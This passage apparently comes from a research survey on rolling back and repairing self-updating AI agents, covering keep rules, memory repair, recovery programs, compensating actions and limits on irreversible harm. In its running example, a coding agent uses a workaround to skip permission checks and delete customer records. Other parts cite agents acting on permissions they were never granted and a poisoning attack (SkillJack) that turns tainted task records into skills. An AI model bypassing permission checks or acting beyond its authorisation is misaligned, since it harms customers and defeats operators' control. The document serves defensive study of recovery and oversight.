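Operators can run one version of the program while the model edits another. They can run the original while the model tries to repair the failed version, or keep the live version running while the model starts again from the original.

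To measure the effect of the starting point, the researchers took 42 unsafe programs written by Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder. Each model had six rounds to repair its own failures, starting from either the failed program or the original, with the same tests, feedback and keep rule. Of the 42 runs that started from the failed program, 14 ended with an unsafe version, compared with only one of those that started from the original.

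Most of the difference came from Qwen. GPT and Sonnet later attempted all 42 repairs, and at most one run ended unsafe with either starting point. Their repairs still took time, so when they edited the failed program under the keep rule, a correct program was live in 245 of 252 rounds for GPT and 239 for Sonnet. When the system restored the original during repairs, a correct program was live in all 252 rounds.

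A model that starts from a failed program has to find the faulty assumption before it can remove it, which probably explains part of the effect. In one recorded case, the failed program stored a user's consent and checked its scope, remaining uses and expiry date, but not whether anything had changed since the user gave it. The repair added that one comparison. On a test with four requests, in which the user withdrew consent after the second, the costs were:

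Failed program: 1 × 12 + 4 × 1 = 16

Repaired program: 4 × 12 + 2 × 1 = 50

Here the penalty is 12 for asking the user and 1 for acting. In this test, the repaired program asks every time because each action changes the version number it compares.

Starting from the original helps more with recovery than with prevention. In 72 runs on consent tasks that began with correct programs, 63 became unsafe at some point when the model edited the live version, and 61 did when it edited the original. But 48 were still unsafe at the end when the model edited the live version, compared with 7 when it edited the original. The disadvantage of starting from the original is that the model has to rediscover any useful improvements made since then.

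### What safe selection costs

The largest experiment followed 288 runs for 12 rounds on tasks involving session permissions, file access, tool approvals and user consent. The table shows how much less the final program costs to run than the original.

| Approach | Fully correct final programs | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the live version, with full tests only from round 4 | 193 of 288 | 60.9% |
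| Edit the original, with full tests only from round 4 | 269 of 288 | 47.9% |
| Validated rollback | 288 of 288 | 43.5% |
| Full tests from the start | 288 of 288 | 43.4% |

Validated rollback and full testing therefore kept most of the savings. The higher figure in the first row is partly misleading, because a program can also save money by skipping a check or leaving work undone.

These savings exclude the cost of testing. If each version handles only one batch of routine work before the next replaces it, testing costs more than the optimisation saves. The total cost under validated rollback, including testing, is 64.8% of the original program's cost with 100 batches per version and 61.8% with 10,000. Because the cost of testing is spread over the batches, this ratio is a + b/B, where B is the number of batches per version. The two figures give a ≈ 0.618 and b ≈ 3.0, so the total cost falls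 below the original program's at about eight batches per version.

The calculation counts service operations but not the language model calls that write the updates. It also omits the value of preventing harm, which may justify the tests even for a version that runs only once.

### Knowing when to retest

A passing result should list the rules and outside services it depends on, so that operators know which changes make it out of date. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to skill libraries. Its tool lists what a skill relies on, such as a package version or a web address, and ignores values that appear only in comments or examples. Checking every value gave a false-alarm rate of 40%, while the tool raised none in 599 cases where nothing important had changed.

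Of 49 real skills, 22 relied on something that had since changed, and the tool found 12 of those 22. In a separate set of repairs, it could not fix any of three skills whose login method had changed. A list of dependencies can therefore prompt an early retest, but operators still need to run the full tests at regular intervals. The list may also omit an assumption nobody noticed, such as that every revocation changes a token's version number.

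The tests themselves can go out of date. Wang and Qi treat a gate's measured accuracy as unknown once the gate's model or settings change, so a person must approve updates until somebody measures the accuracy again.

### Do the results apply to memory and model weights?

There is good evidence of similar failures in memory. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, tested agents that rely on a stored record of who may do what. A language model updates the record as new messages arrive, and if its update is invalid twice, the system keeps the previous record. Under this keep rule, the agent can continue to use a permission that the failed update would have removed.

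Cerruti and colleagues tried to remedy this by telling the model to record only permissions that an authorised person had granted. Unauthorised actions fell in procurement and finance tasks but rose from 10.5% to 20.4% in cybersecurity tasks, where the instruction led to more invalid updates. When the record wrongly showed a permission, agents acted on it in 99.0% of trials. After the researchers corrected the record, the agents did so in one of 390 trials.

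Rebuilding the record from the full message history is like editing the original program. Rebuilding it after every third block of messages reduced unauthorised actions from 27.7% to 4.3% on average, but the model had to read up to three times as much text. The benefit did not always last. In a small test, the rate was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading message and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. The cases were synthetic, so the rates in real use may differ.

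Memory systems may also return a policy that they have already marked as revoked. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) studied two systems that did this, one of them only after the testers changed a default setting. Both ranked the revoked policy above its replacement, and agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling the agents to ignore outdated facts reduced the rate only to 37.2%, because nothing in the text showed which policy was current. Filtering out revoked records when the agent searched its memory reduced the rate to zero. Stored permissions, like stored programs, need to be checked when they are used. Only 72 of the 435 works in the *Always-On Agents* survey deal with permissions.

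The evidence for model weights is much weaker, because none of these experiments changed weights. The flaw in the keep rule follows from the rule's logic, so it would affect a neural network as much as a small program, but the measured recovery rates and savings may not carry over. A small program either passes or fails each of a few dozen tests, while a language model misbehaves at some rate, so deciding whether an old version still passes takes many more tests. Starting from the original would mean retraining from an earlier checkpoint, which takes a lot of compute and discards whatever the model has learned since. Wang and Qi expect that switching back to a saved adapter would undo a weight update, but they tested only changes to prompts.

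*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* also assumes a correct original program, correct tests and clearly written permission rules. A general-purpose agent may have none of these. In one experiment, models optimised the notes and conversation history of airline and retail agents. Validated rollback ended up using about 4% more tokens than the starting version, and six rounds of changes did not clearly make the agents more likely to propose unauthorised actions. The experiment did not introduce a new permission rule partway through, so it did not test whether such a rule would invalidate a known-good version of the agent.

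## Repairing what later versions inherited and what was done outside the system

Restoring Monday's checkpoint removes the workaround from the coding agent, but by Friday its effects may have spread beyond what the checkpoint covers. Suppose that on Wednesday the agent used the workaround to delete a customer's records, then wrote in its memory that repairs go faster without the permission check. That afternoon, another team copied the skill containing the workaround to its own agent. On Thursday morning, a developer trained a new model on records of the agent's work.

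| What the workaround led to | After the rollback | What repair takes |
|---|---|---|
| Summary in the agent's memory | Gone, if the checkpoint includes memory | A search for other copies, for example in a cache |
| Copy in the other team's agent | Still in use | The other team has to remove it |
| Model trained on the agent's work | Still in use | Returning to earlier weights, or retraining without those records |
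| Deleted customer records | Still missing | A backup, if one exists |

### Tracing descendants

Entry 356 of the audit trail records that the workaround was admitted as a skill. Operators can find the summary and the deletion by following the links forward from that entry. They will find the copied skill and the new model only if the other team and the developer recorded where their material came from.

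*MEMOREPAIR* (2026) describes a system that withdraws everything derived from a faulty item, rebuilds what it can from sound sources and puts only the validated results back into use. One missing link between items can hide a whole chain of later ones. When the testers removed 1% of the recorded links, the leakage rate was 17.7%.

Searching for suspicious content is a poor substitute for recorded links between data and what was derived from it. *SkillJack* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that turns poisoned records of past tasks into a reusable skill. It reports a safety detection rate of 98.5% for the poisoned records but 11.4% for the skills extracted from them. After the testers deleted the original records, 80.0% of the attacks carried by skills still worked. In another study cited in the paper, eight planted malicious skills led agents to write between 31 and 64 new ones,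 depending on the model.

A recorded link does not prove that a fault passed along it. The other team's agent might have found the same workaround independently. Gong and colleagues therefore recommend testing descendants or intervening on the suspected source. For example, the other team could remove the copied skill and see whether its agent still skips the permission check. They also advise listing separately the descendants that passed a test, those that haven't been tested and those that can't be reached, because counting all three as clean would overstate the recovery.

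### Recovering step by step

The survey by Chen and colleagues covers 683 papers on agents that update themselves. Its account of recovery amounts to six steps:

1. Find the origin. Operators trace the harmful action back to the stored item that caused it and the update that admitted that item. If they blame the wrong component, they may retrain a model when they should have removed a memory.
2. Contain the fault. They block the item from further use, pause external actions if necessary, and keep a copy as evidence.
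3. List the descendants. The search covers summaries, search indexes, caches, skills, permissions, shared files and models.
4. Repair or revoke each descendant. Some need a correction or a narrower permitted use, while others have to go.
5. Test for leftover influence. Operators give the repaired system tasks that used to trigger the fault, including tasks that do not mention the original item.
6. Resume updating and test again. They let the system make a set number of further updates and repeat the same tests.

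The fourth step depends on the kind of descendant. *MemTX* (2026) describes a memory system that revokes beliefs based on a faulty record but quarantines summaries and shared copies until it can rebuild them from the remaining sources. In the example, the agent could rewrite its summary from the week's other tasks.

The first team can report the fault to the other team but may have no right to change that team's agent. Chen and colleagues suggest distinguishing between telling the other team, getting its confirmation that it has disabled the skill, and verifying that the skill no longer has any effect. If the other team confirms by email that it has disabled the skill, the first team has still not verified that the skill has no effect.

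The last step is necessary because a repaired system may develop the fault again. If the coding agent starts skipping permission checks 50 updates later, operators may have missed a descendant, the agent may have rediscovered the workaround, or a changed evaluator may have started rewarding it. The audit trail can help operators work out which happened.

Teams can rehearse all this before an incident. Gong and colleagues propose that testers start from a saved state, introduce a controlled fault and let the system update. The testers then remove the source of the fault but keep everything the system has learned since, and measure how much harmful behaviour remains. After repairing the system, they let it resume updating to see whether the fault returns and whether useful abilities survive.

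Chen and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence on repairing descendants or on testing once updates resume. Of the 12 groups of benchmarks and related studies they compared, 11 directly tested whether stored items affect later behaviour. None directly tested rollback or verified deletion, although two groups provided partial evidence on each. The comparison covers selected studies, so it doesn't measure how common such tests are across the field.

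Repair can also remove useful abilities. SafeEvolve, one system in the survey, narrows unsafe skills and retires those with bad results. This cut the rate at which harmful behaviour carried over into fresh sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%, but success on useful tasks in those sessions also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%, a loss that testing only for safety would have missed.

### EvoUndo's recovery programs

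Operators would have less to reconstruct after a fault if every update came with a tested way to undo it. *EvoUndo* applies this idea to changes that a language model makes to its agent's prompts, tools, settings and surrounding software. Along with each change, the model must supply:

- a witness program, which saves the information needed to undo the change
- a recovery program, which uses that information to restore the earlier state
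- an effect contract, which lists the parts of the system that the change affects

Suppose a change raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60. Afterwards, the settings contain only the number 60, so the recovery program cannot determine the old limit from them. The saved information, called the witness, records that the setting existed and was 30. If the setting did not exist before the change, the witness records that instead, and the recovery program deletes the setting.

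In slightly simplified notation, if s is the state before the change, the restored state is

ŝ = u(m(s), w(s), r(s))

Here m is the change, w is the witness program and u is the recovery program. The receipt r lists resources that the change created, such as a network connection. The system needs a receipt because a witness saved before the change cannot identify a connection that does not exist yet. Recovery succeeds if ŝ matches s in every respect that matters. For example, a file's contents must match, but its timestamp may differ.

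A recovery program that always sets the limit to 30 would work in the state that the model observed but fail on a server where the limit had been 45. EvoUndo therefore tries each recovery program on ten other states and gives the model feedback on failures. It then tests programs that pass all ten on 40 hidden states, half of which have unfamiliar features such as conflicting network connections. A program must succeed in at least 19 of the 20 more familiar states and at least 19 of the 20 unfamiliar ones.

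The checker verifies the model's effect contract by comparing the state before and after the change, and it rejects the proposal if the contract leaves anything out. In an audit of 300 deliberately incomplete contracts, the checker caught every omission, and it raised no false alarms on 300 complete ones.

The model must write its recovery program in a recovery language, which has a fixed set of permitted operations. The basic language can restore settings, prompts, tools and the rules that decide which model handles a request. The extended language can also restore files, network connections, event handlers and the order of the programs that process each request. The extended language can undo several kinds of change in reverse order.

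In the main experiment, a model proposed changes for 600 tasks, and 478 of the changes improved the agent. Of these, 197 (41%) failed the recovery test. The model then had up to four attempts to fix each failed change's recovery program without altering the change itself. The table shows how many it fixed.

| Feedback on failures | Basic language | Extended language |
|---|---|---|
| Type of fault only | 0 of 197 | 180 of 197 |
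| Exact location and details | 38 of 197 | 167 of 197 |

The choice of language mattered most. A separate program with access to the full state could undo only 48 of the 197 changes in the basic language, so better feedback could not have helped with most of them. In the extended language, detailed feedback slightly reduced successful repairs, though this did not happen with a second model.

Stricter testing also rejects some recovery programs that would have passed the hidden tests. On 300 new tasks, increasing the number of practice states from 2 to 20 reduced the false-positive rate from 16.8% to zero, but the share of tasks for which the model found an acceptable recovery program fell from 49.7% to 35.0%.

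A simpler method, the effect-scoped snapshot, did better than EvoUndo at undoing only the first of two changes. It saves the old values of only the items that a change touches.

| Method | Second change in a different part | Second change in the same part | Average storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full snapshot | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 | 1,165 bytes |
| Effect-scoped snapshot | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 | 178 bytes |
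| EvoUndo | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 | 394 bytes |

EvoUndo never succeeded where the effect-scoped snapshot failed. For ordinary files, settings and skills, teams should therefore start by saving the old values. Recovery programs may be more useful for things that cannot be restored from a saved copy, such as an open connection, but the experiments did not show this. Neither method worked reliably when both changes affected the same part of the system. Because EvoUndo models the state of a single agent's software, it could remove the workaround from the coding agent but not from the other team's agent or the trained model.

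### Compensating for external effects

Actions outside the system differ in what it takes to undo them. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that reading information changes nothing, so it needs no rollback, and that some changes have an exact inverse. Others don't, but a further action, which engineers call a compensating action, can still bring about an acceptable result.

A refund is a compensating action. Suppose an agent pays $500 to the wrong supplier on Wednesday, at a bank fee of $15, and the supplier refunds the money on Friday:

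Wednesday: −500 − 15 = −515

Friday: +500

Balance: −15

The refund does not erase the payment. The bank's records show both, and the company lost the fee and went without the money for two days. If operators restored Tuesday's accounts and lost the record of the payment, the refund would look like unexplained income. The accounts should instead keep the payment and add the refund.

For a task with several steps, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends an older database method called the saga pattern, which pairs each step with a compensating action. If an agent reserves stock, charges a customer's card and then fails to arrange delivery, the system refunds the card and releases the stock. Permission for the original action also covers its compensation, so the refund needs no new approval. Agents working at the same time may need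 to coordinate, since one may already have acted on another's results.

Compensation requires a record of what happened, and a rollback can remove that record. In an example from *Safe to Resume?*, an agent asks a cloud service for a new access credential and crashes before writing down its identifier. After operators restore an earlier state, the agent asks again and receives a second credential. The first may still work, but the agent has no record of it and nobody knows to revoke it.

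One remedy is to keep a record of every external request outside the checkpoint and block a retry until the outcome of the first attempt is known. Chen and colleagues describe AID-Guard, which does this for payments and similar actions. It produced no duplicate effects in ten crash tests with the payment company Stripe. However, its strictest settings reduced the share of harmless tasks that agents completed by 43.8 percentage points for one model and 35.4 for another. In a separate test, allowing up to three calls of a specified type, rather than a single exact call, recovered some of this loss, and none of the 864 attacks caused an unsafe effect.

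### Limits on irreversible actions

Rolling back an AI system cannot unsend an email that the recipient has read, restore a file whose only copy the system deleted, or undo an injury that a vehicle caused. After a leak, a company can replace a password, but it cannot make a medical record private again.

Preparation can make some of these actions reversible. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving the affected state before any destructive action within the system's control. If the coding agent had been required to copy the customer's records before deleting them, operators could have restored them on Friday. For irreversible actions on outside services, it recommends requiring a person's approval first.

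Where approving every action is impractical, operators can limit the total damage. If an agent makes up to n payments an hour of at most a dollars each, operators need T hours to notice and stop it, and they can recover a fraction f of the money, then

largest permanent loss = n × T × a × (1 − f)

If an agent makes 40 payments an hour of up to $200 each, operators take three hours to stop it, and 80% of the money is recovered, the loss could reach 40 × 3 × $200 × 0.2 = $4,800. Reducing the payment limit to $40 would cut this to $960. The payment service could also hold every payment for more than three hours, so that operators could cancel them all. Emails cannot be recovered once sent, so only a delay, a limit on their number or prior approval helps.

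The limits must also account for actions that become harder to reverse over time. *MemTX* labels each tool in advance as reversible or irreversible, and acknowledges that this misses cases such as a refund that becomes irreversible once it settles. A payment that the bank can cancel for an hour should count as reversible only for that hour. The system also logs only that compensation is due, so operators still have to check that someone carried it out.

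### What a rollback restores in a robot

Restoring a robot's software may be easy, but as *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out, it does not repair a damaged object or undo wear on the robot's body. A person may also have to put objects back in place before the robot can try again.

Suppose an update makes a robot grip 40% harder, and in two days it cracks several parts and wears down its gripper pads. Restoring the previous controller brings back the gentler grip, but that controller passed its tests with unworn pads and may drop things with worn ones. Because nobody has tested the restored software on the robot in its current condition, operators need to inspect the hardware, recalibrate it if necessary and repeat the physical tests.

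Luo and colleagues add that an automatic check can misjudge whether a grasp succeeded because its sensors do not detect everything. A check after a rollback could have the same weakness, so the robot might report a successful recovery while holding a part with a hairline crack.

A physical process that an AI system has set off can continue after the rollback. Gong and colleagues give the example of a self-updating controller for an electricity grid. If it causes a cascade of failures, returning to the previous controller does not stop the cascade, and engineers must stabilise the grid separately. Because physical damage can be permanent, limits on a robot's force, speed and working area should sit outside the software that the robot can update.

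### Selective repair or full rollback

Full rollback discards every update since the checkpoint, good or bad. Selective repair keeps the good updates but can miss unrecorded descendants of the bad ones. Experiments on memory give some idea of the trade-off.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, tested selective repair on 150 simulated tasks in shopping, travel and customer support. Their method starts from memories already identified as faulty. It follows recorded links to everything that may depend on them, but keeps any item that independent evidence also supports. It then deletes the faulty memories and reruns only the steps needed to correct the agent's last answer.

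The table compares this method with three alternatives. Wang and colleagues report separately how often the repair produced a correct answer and how often the error returned when they repeated the user's last request. "Stayed correct" combines these two rates.

| Approach | Correct after repair | Stayed correct | Harmless memories kept | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective repair | 85.3% | 62.7% | 100% | 5.7 |
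| Repair planned by a language model | 77.3% | 68.0% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Selective deletion, rerunning most steps | 84.0% | 78.0% | 100% | 24.0 |
| Clearing all memory | 40.7% | 32.7% | 0% | 4.0 |

Selective repair looks best immediately afterwards but does worse than two of the alternatives when the request is repeated. Most of the recurring errors involved outdated memories that an earlier update should have removed. Deleting only the faulty memories and rerunning most of the agent's steps gave the most lasting repairs, but took about four times as many model calls. The extra calls are probably worthwhile when the fault is harmful.

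These results are weaker evidence about descendants than they appear to be. Of 143 memories derived from faulty ones, 141 had independent support under the method's rules, and the method did not quarantine any. The rules are lenient, since a travel plan with a destination and a budget counts as supported even if a sound source confirms only the destination. Clearing all memory is also much more drastic than returning to Monday's checkpoint, which keeps everything the agent learned before the fault.

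The choice depends on what a missed descendant could do. Let p be the chance that selective repair misses one, H the harm it would cause, and V the value of the good updates that a full rollback would discard. If the rollback would remove every descendant inside the system, it is better when

p × H > V

If p is 10% and V is 20, selective repair is better when a missed descendant would cost 50, because the expected loss is 5, which is less than 20. If it would cost 1,000, the expected loss is 100 and full rollback is better. Poor records raise p, so a team that cannot trace its updates should roll back more readily. *Always-On Agents*, in its discussion of disposable state, considers the objection that agents can overwrite a wrong preference or an outdated plan. Overwriting is reasonable when little depends on the item, but not when the item grants a permission or has already led to actions.

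Operators can also combine the two approaches by restoring Monday's checkpoint with updates switched off, then putting the week's useful updates through the current gate one at a time. Any update derived from the workaround would stay out until somebody repaired it. This takes longer than a plain rollback, but a missing link is less dangerous because every update has to pass the gate again. Reapplying updates selectively is much harder with model weights, because each round of training builds on everything before it.
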